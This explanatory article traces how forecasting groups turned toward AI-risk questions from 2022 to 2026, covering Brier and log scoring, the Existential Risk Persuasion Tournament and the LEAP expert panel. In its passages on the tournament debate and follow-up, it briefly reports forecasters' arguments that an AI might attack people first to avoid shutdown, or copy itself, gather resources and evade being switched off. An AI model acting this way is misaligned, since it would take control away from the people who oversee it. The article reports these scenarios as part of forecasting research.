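# How forecasting organizations turned to AI forecasters and AI-risk questions, 2022 to 2026

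## Human forecasting in 2022 and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events by weighing evidence, in cases where no large structured dataset settles the answer. An insurer can estimate the yearly risk of a flood from decades of records, but no such records exist for the chance that Greece leaves the eurozone, so a forecaster has to gather news, precedents and arguments and turn them into a number. By 2022 a small field had grown up around this work, with its own websites, companies, research groups and charitable funders. Over the next four years much of the field moved toward artificial intelligence (AI). Some organizations built or tested programs that forecast, some asked people about the dangers of AI, and some worked on predicting when advanced AI would arrive. Whether human forecasting shrank as a result depends on what human forecasters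 did and how they scored their forecasts.

One argument for numerical forecasts is that words can be misread. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use this story to argue for numerical estimates in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. They also acknowledge an objection, which goes back to Mill and Keynes, that a one-off event has no probability to estimate. They reply that one can collect hundreds of forecasts about one-off events and check the numbers against what happens.

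### Tetlock's tournaments

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, first made that check on political experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, who were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues concede in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the study gave the specialists little reason to try hard. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

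From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded a forecasting contest among five university teams. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil, clashes in the East China Sea and who would become president of Russia. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers, and IARPA scored all the teams by the same rule. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

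*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project also ran inside the contest. In the first year, the project randomly assigned more than 2,000 volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working. The best training module took about 45 minutes and taught people to begin with a reference class (how often have events like this happened before?), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some argued in teams, and some traded in a prediction market. Training improved forecasts, and teams forecast better than individuals.

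The project chose its superforecasters after that first year. It took the five most accurate people from each of its twelve experimental conditions, 60 people or about the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams for the second year. They outscored every other group by a wide margin, though their scores should have fallen back toward the average if they had come from luck. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in the regular teams.

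This result doesn't isolate talent, because the project gave these people better teammates and a flattering label while testing whether their skill would last. Tetlock and colleagues left open how they would have done without the label. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The design doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

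Part of the project's winning margin came from how it combined the forecasts, not from the forecasters themselves. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that better recruits, training and teamwork (or markets) each added roughly 10% to accuracy, while better statistics for combining the forecasts added a further 35%. The main technique was "extremizing", or pushing the combined forecast toward 0 or 1. Suppose three people hold different pieces of evidence and each arrives at 70%. Together they know more than any one of them, so the pooled evidence may well justify a higher figure. The algorithm raises the odds, here 7 to 3, to a power that the statisticians estimate from past questions. A power of 2 would turn 70% into about 84%.

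The popular claim that superforecasters in the tournaments beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to secrets, by 30% goes beyond the evidence. The forum post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced it to a study that compared the analysts' internal prediction market with several of the project's methods. The project's best algorithm did beat that market, but it drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as the superforecasters, and the study had no group made up of superforecasters alone. When the reviewers compared the analysts' market with the project's own prediction market, the two did about equally well. They found only one study, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage in it was around 3%. There is therefore strong evidence that superforecasters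 beat the general public, but little evidence that they beat specialists. This matters for any later claim that a machine is "as good as the best humans", because such claims usually treat superforecasters as the best humans.

### The organizations and the people who paid for them

By 2022, several kinds of organization collected forecasts. Open platforms let anyone forecast. Metaculus, one of the best known, rewards users mainly with reputation, though it also runs tournaments with cash prizes. For each question, it publishes a Community Prediction, the median of users' forecasts with recent ones weighted more. On prediction markets such as Manifold and Polymarket, users bet on outcomes. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 70 cents, traders read the price as a probability of about 70%.

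Firms such as Hypermind and Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Tetlock's winning team, sold forecasts to clients. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, published forecasts on AI and other subjects. Research groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute studied how to get better forecasts from people. Toolmakers such as the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) wrote software for building and sharing estimates.

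Effective altruists, who use evidence to work out where money and careers do the most good, became important backers of forecasting. They classed it as a way of "improving institutional decision-making". The careers organization 80,000 Hours introduced the idea in its *New problem profile* with the example of the invasion of Iraq. According to the profile, the US government justified the war with an intelligence claim that Iraq "highly probably" had weapons of mass destruction, a phrase that left policymakers to guess how sure the analysts were. A great many lives depend on the decisions a few governments and companies make about pandemics, wars and dangerous technologies. If those decisions rest on predictions, even slightly better probabilities could be very valuable.

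80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* gives an example from the organization's own work of how a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive changes its advice. If the date is close, it makes sense to persuade mid-career professionals to switch to AI safety now, but if it is decades away, there is time to train students.

Forecasting's weak point was turning better probabilities into better decisions. 80,000 Hours admitted that it knew little about how far better forecasting improves decisions in practice, especially in large institutions, and warned that the methods might soon reach their limits. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* holds that forecasts have impact to the extent that they directly affect important decisions, so even a perfectly accurate forecast has no impact if no official reads it. Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called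 Coefficient Giving, funded forecasting despite these doubts. It had already supported Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute when it made forecasting a grant programme of its own, as Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program*.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. IARPA used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some researchers, including Mellers, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

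Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they exaggerate to 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.17, and at 100% it is 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that sets the score equal to the probability placed on the right answer. Under that rule, a forecaster who honestly gives a fair die a 17% chance of landing on six scores 0.72 on average, while one who falsely says 5% scores 0.80.

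Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The log score is ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the score if the event happens, but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if it doesn't.

The peer score compares people. It is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the same question, so the peer scores on any question add up to zero. With only two forecasters it becomes the head-to-head score, which Metaculus uses to compare bots (programs that forecast with language models) with the Pro Forecasters it pays. Suppose the bots say 60%, the professionals say 80% and the event happens. The bots get

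100 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ −29.

If the event does not happen, the bots gave 40% to the right answer and the professionals gave 20%, so the bots get 100 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ +69. But if such events happen 80% of the time, losses of 29 come four times as often as gains of 69, so the bots still average about −9 over many questions. This average, the result of saying 60% whenever the true probability is 80%, is a useful reference point for the single- and double-digit averages that these contests produce.

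A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well. Averages over a hundred or so questions have a wide margin of error, though, and if that margin includes zero, the result is parity, meaning that the data don't establish which side is better. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports such a case. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a real advantage.

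For questions with a numerical answer, such as next month's inflation rate, the forecaster submits a whole probability curve, and Metaculus takes the logarithm of the curve's height at the true value. It then appears to halve the result. Its FAQ gives 408 as the highest possible peer score on these questions, which is half of what the yes/no formula would produce from the steepest and flattest curves Metaculus allows. Metaculus does not state the halving for peer scores, but an earlier copy of its *Scores FAQ* shows a division by 2 in the numerical version of a related score. A head-to-head average from a contest with both kinds of question therefore combines two scales.

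### Calibration, and why the questions have to match

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Because one question can't show this, researchers group many forecasts by probability and compare each group's probability with how often the events happened. When Mellers and colleagues did this, they found that their volunteers were well calibrated overall but somewhat overconfident. Calibration was worst at the extreme, where forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time.

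A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between the events being forecast. If 30% of the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster splits the questions into two equal groups, says 10% for one and 50% for the other, and is right about both frequencies. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better score, 0.17. Researchers call the difference of 0.04 resolution, the skill of telling likely events from unlikely ones, and it accounted for much of the superforecasters' advantage.

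A score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knows that each event has a 5% chance will average just under 0.05, while nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on true coin flips. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can therefore look better than an excellent one with hard questions. In Metaculus's early bot contests, the bots' baseline scores, which compare a forecaster with a flat guess of 50%, fell from one quarter to the next even though the organizers believed the bots had improved. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* attributes the fall to the organizers' choice to ask more uncertain questions. Question difficulty has little effect on peer scores, because they compare forecasters on the same questions.

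Timing matters almost as much. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year of IARPA's tournament for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores are halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Regular teams with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
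| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

An untrained person forecasting in the last week did about as well as a superforecaster forecasting in the first week. Comparing a late human forecast with an early machine forecast, or the reverse, would therefore mostly measure the difference in timing.

A fair comparison scores forecasters on the same questions at the same time, or adjusts for the differences. Because their volunteers chose which questions to answer, Mellers and colleagues measured each forecaster against the others on the same question before averaging. Even with this adjustment, a comparison needs many questions, because one unexpected event can make better forecasters score worse. In late 2011, the best forecasters gave a low and falling probability to a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death,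 and trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone.

### What "turning to AI" can mean

Three quite different changes go by this name, and only one of them puts a machine in the forecaster's place.

AI can make the forecasts itself. A developer gives a language model a scaffold (prompts, search tools and steps that improve its forecasts) and asks it for a probability, such as the chance that a ceasefire will hold until June. A person could do the same job, so AI can directly replace human work.

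An organization can make AI the subject of its forecasts by asking its usual human forecasters how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is, or how a model will score on a test next year. People still do all the judging, but they may spend less time on other subjects, such as elections or epidemics.

Organizations can also combine AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. 80,000 Hours drew on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra based on computing power, surveys of experts, and Samotsvety's estimate. Each used a different method, nobody knew which was best, and 80,000 Hours wanted more guidance on combining them. Combining forecasts requires deciding whether they refer to the same event and how much weight to give each. A person or a program can do this, so a combined timeline alone is not evidence of which one did it.

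Showing that human-only work declined would require before-and-after figures for how many questions people answered, how many forecasters an organization paid, and how much clients and grantmakers spent on human forecasts. The human share of forecasts is a poor substitute because it can fall while human work grows. Suppose people answered all 100 questions on a platform in 2022, and in 2026 people answered 120 and bots answered 300 others. The human share would have dropped from 100% to 29%, although people answered 20% more questions.

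A fall in the amounts would still need an explanation. AI replaced people if a firm dismissed its forecasters and sold the same clients a bot's answers, but it may have played no part if the staff left when a grant ran out. Accuracy contests can't establish whether AI replaced people, since a bot that matches human accuracy gives clients a reason to switch but doesn't show that any have. Human forecasting also has to be defined. A forecaster who has a chatbot find a few articles and then makes up their own mind is still doing human work, but one who starts from the model's probability and adjusts it by a few points probably isn't.

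## The Forecasting Research Institute's panels on AI risk and AI progress

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects still use human forecasters, but a growing share of the questions are about AI. Philip Tetlock co-founded the institute to study how people forecast and how to improve it. Its first big project, in 2022, asked about AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By the second half of 2025, everything the institute announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, involved AI. It posted a study of biological risks from language models in July, a check on its 2022 forecasts in September, a test of how well language models forecast in October and a new expert panel on AI in November.

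The 2022 project partly explains the shift. Its participants disagreed about AI more than about any other danger, and their views barely converged after months of argument.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's earlier contests asked about events in the near future, so organizers could soon check the forecasts. This doesn't work for existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many people who forecast the chance of extinction by 2100 won't live to see the answer, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to reward accurate forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a March 2022 paper by Tetlock, Ezra Karger (now the institute's research director) and others, proposed a new kind of tournament. It would still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy, but would add other ways to reward good work on distant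 questions.

The institute tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts, describes the procedure. Participants first answered the questions alone, then debated their answers online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group for another round of debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. The organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities would bring the two sides together.

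The institute offered money for persuasion as well as accuracy. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and those whose explanations helped others forecast better could win prizes. The institute could use ordinary scoring for questions that would resolve within a few years. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

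Suppose a participant thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5% and the typical expert to say 4%. The participant submits all three numbers, and reciprocal scoring grades the last two by how close they are to the groups' actual forecasts. The idea is that if careful people tend to find the truth, predicting their conclusions requires much the same research as finding the truth. In an earlier randomized experiment, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters scored by the Brier rule. But that comparison needed questions with known answers, so it can't establish that the method works for forecasts about 2100. And if the whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards participants for predicting that mistake.

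### How far apart the groups were

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. "Catastrophe" means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The expert figures cover only the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered, out of 80 experts in total.

| Event and date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
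|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median estimates for extinction from any cause of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups were closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

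Despite their low estimates, superforecasters wanted more work on AI risk. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. In the final survey, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought current spending on AI risk was too low.

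The groups' written arguments were mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it could plausibly kill everyone if it did. Skeptics argued that millions of people live in remote places, that killing them would take a lot of resources, that an AI would have little reason to do it, and that humans would fight back. Those who were more worried replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies that don't exist yet, and might need to succeed only once. They added that it might attack first to stop people from shutting it down.

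Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive account for only part of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts. The institute's final survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor fully, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement concerns what happens after such AI exists.

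### Why so few people changed their minds

*The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, presents the failure to converge as the main surprise. Few participants changed their forecasts much, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

The format may be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled spending roughly 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. About 51% of the experts, whose knowledge was supposed to inform the debate, dropped out before it ended, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

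The choice of experts also affected the size of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists had worried about AI risk for years before 2022. The experts' 3% is therefore the view of a small group of volunteers, many from one intellectual community, rather than of AI researchers in general.

The wording of a question can greatly change estimates of such small probabilities. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected because they had thought about the topic or were used to probabilities. This seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be as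 large as the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction caused by AI by 2030, and larger than the gap for 2100.

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, to find out whether better discussion would help. It brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned group gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.1%. The participants hardly changed their estimates, even though they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and Karger thought they largely understood each other's arguments by the end.

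The institute also asked them to name possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. One was a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Even the best short-term question could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

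The groups agreed far more about longer periods. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important areas by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore over how quickly powerful AI would lead to disaster, which is hard to settle with questions that resolve by 2030.

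### How the 2022 forecasts had done by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the tournament's forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers (the institute seems to count each date or part of a question separately). Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of the tournament's groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

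The experts' forecasts on AI were more accurate, though both groups underestimated progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary of the study, gives the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests. Three were standard benchmarks: MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

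| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a contest had used the head-to-head score for the Olympiad forecasts, the experts would have earned 100 × ln(0.086 / 0.023), or about +132. This is a large win on one question, even though the experts also thought the result very unlikely. But the four outcomes aren't independent tests, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. A person who underestimated those advances would probably miss on all four.

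The experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall.

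Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored cautious forecasts. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The study is therefore better evidence for combining forecasts than for trusting any one superforecaster or expert.

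### What short-term accuracy says about 2100

The tournament's designers hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far they haven't. The institute found that every correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their level of worry about the distant future was close to zero.

Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Faster progress makes AGI by 2070 more plausible, which gives them some reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, but their own answers suggest that the increase should be limited. Even when they assumed AGI by 2070, they gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance. Someone who thinks the right figure is 3% or 10% has to show that superforecasters are wrong about what advanced AI will do, and forecasts of mathematics scores are weak evidence about that.

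Participants with better reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at guessing other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters may simply know what their friends think, since they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

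Waiting until 2100 would not settle the question either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then, and the AI experts gave it 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so survival would be only very slight evidence that the superforecasters had the better estimate. The questions that resolve in 2030 may be more useful, because some concern earlier steps in the argument. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

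### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began monthly surveys about AI, which it plans to run for three years. Its *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the panel, known as LEAP. The panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population. In each round of questions, called a wave, panelists give probabilities and explain their reasoning in writing.

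Repeated surveys of the same people can separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the median date for AGI in large expert surveys moved from 2061 to 2047, but the reason is unclear. The experts may have learned from recent progress, or they may have followed an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away. Following individuals through many survey waves could help distinguish between these explanations.

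LEAP suggests that interest in AI has not reduced human forecasting, at least at this institute. The tournament had 169 participants, while LEAP has about 1,800, most of them from the general public. The work has grown less than these numbers suggest, since a monthly survey takes far less time than a five-month tournament. But the institute now asks people for their judgments much more often than it did in 2022. The range of topics has narrowed, because even the questions about health, crime and democracy are now usually about how AI will affect them.

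The first three waves covered work, science, energy, medicine and business. In the first wave, panelists rated AI's likely effects by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expert expected AI to reach 7.86, close to electricity.

The institute misreported another result from these early waves. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The two quantities can differ, since a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the others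 to call it rapid. The institute corrected both the post and the report after readers pointed out the problem.

When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about the Richter scale in April and May 2026, panelists expected somewhat larger effects than before. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. This was a modest shift across the panel, with most individuals moving by less than one level.

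### When the panel expects AGI

In the same wave, panelists forecast whether and when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065.

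The experts' median 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying it by their median 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050. On the experts' figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

The definition of AGI also pushes the date back. A commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as a human doing the same work. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but not air traffic controllers would not qualify. The institute compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if people get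 better at their jobs with AI's help. People who expect AGI within a few years often have a much weaker definition in mind, so their dates don't necessarily conflict with LEAP's.

The panel decides whether AGI has arrived, which gives the question a clear way to resolve but makes the forecast partly about the panelists' opinions. A majority might recognize AGI late, or panelists might disagree about whether a system meets every part of the definition.

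The forecasts on near-term questions can be checked sooner. METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Much of the growth that panelists expected over eight months had therefore happened before the survey closed.

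This doesn't prove their forecasts wrong, since progress could have stalled for the rest of the year, but it resembles the mistake from 2022.

Superforecasters may have revised their forecasts more than experts did. In 2022 they thought rapid AI progress was much less likely than experts did. In 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts, and their median AGI date was also slightly earlier. But the two projects recruited different people, and LEAP's much larger expert panel may include more skeptics than the tournament's did, which could partly explain the reversal.

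### Questions about harms and benefits

In May and June 2026 the institute returned to the tournament's question about whether AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12% without assuming either scenario. LEAP's experts therefore seem less worried than the tournament's, even though AI had advanced faster than expected. A likely reason is the tournament's narrow recruitment.

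The panelists thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%. Panelists most often pointed to cyberattacks and to errors that AI might introduce into critical infrastructure. Such an event could happen within a few years, so this question is much more likely to test the panel's forecasts than one about the end of the century.

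In the same wave, panelists also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't resolve the question, because the models were already public. A forecast can therefore miss a change that matters to policymakers.

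The institute has studied biological risk separately since the tournament. In 2022 its funders worried that public discussion of engineered diseases could spread dangerous ideas, so the institute kept the question out of the main contest and asked it in a survey afterwards. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave engineered diseases a 0.8% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, slightly below the 1% for natural ones. For *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025), the institute asked experts and skilled forecasters about biological dangers that large language models might increase.

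Other waves covered robotics, security and AI research. Wave 5, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's summary of the answers.

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and appears to be the latest with published results, asked about AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Experts also expected yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 to fall to 500,000 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. But they expected people worldwide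 to rate their lives at about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 in 2040, barely above the 2025 figure of 5.44.

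## Metaculus, Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project: forecasting when advanced AI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Metaculus users put it at 2030. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, each give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These groups define advanced AI differently and use different methods. Metaculus combines the forecasts of nearly 2,000 users, and Samotsvety pooled the judgments of about ten strong forecasters. The AI Futures Project extrapolates trends with a mathematical model, but people still choose the model's most important numbers.

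### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one now asks about "weakly general" AI, and Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives an early version of its rules. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which it tries to convince judges that it is human, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
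- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must be unified, rather than four separate programs joined together. For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress during the game.

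The harder question is about the "first general AI system". A copy on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also show expertise in many fields and, as the blog Forecasting AI Futures notes, handle physical objects well enough to assemble a model Ferrari.

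The headline date for each question is the median of users' combined probability curves. Recent forecasts get more weight, so on a question with *n* forecasters, roughly √*n* new forecasts are enough to change the date substantially. On a question that 1,800 people have answered, that is about 42 forecasts.

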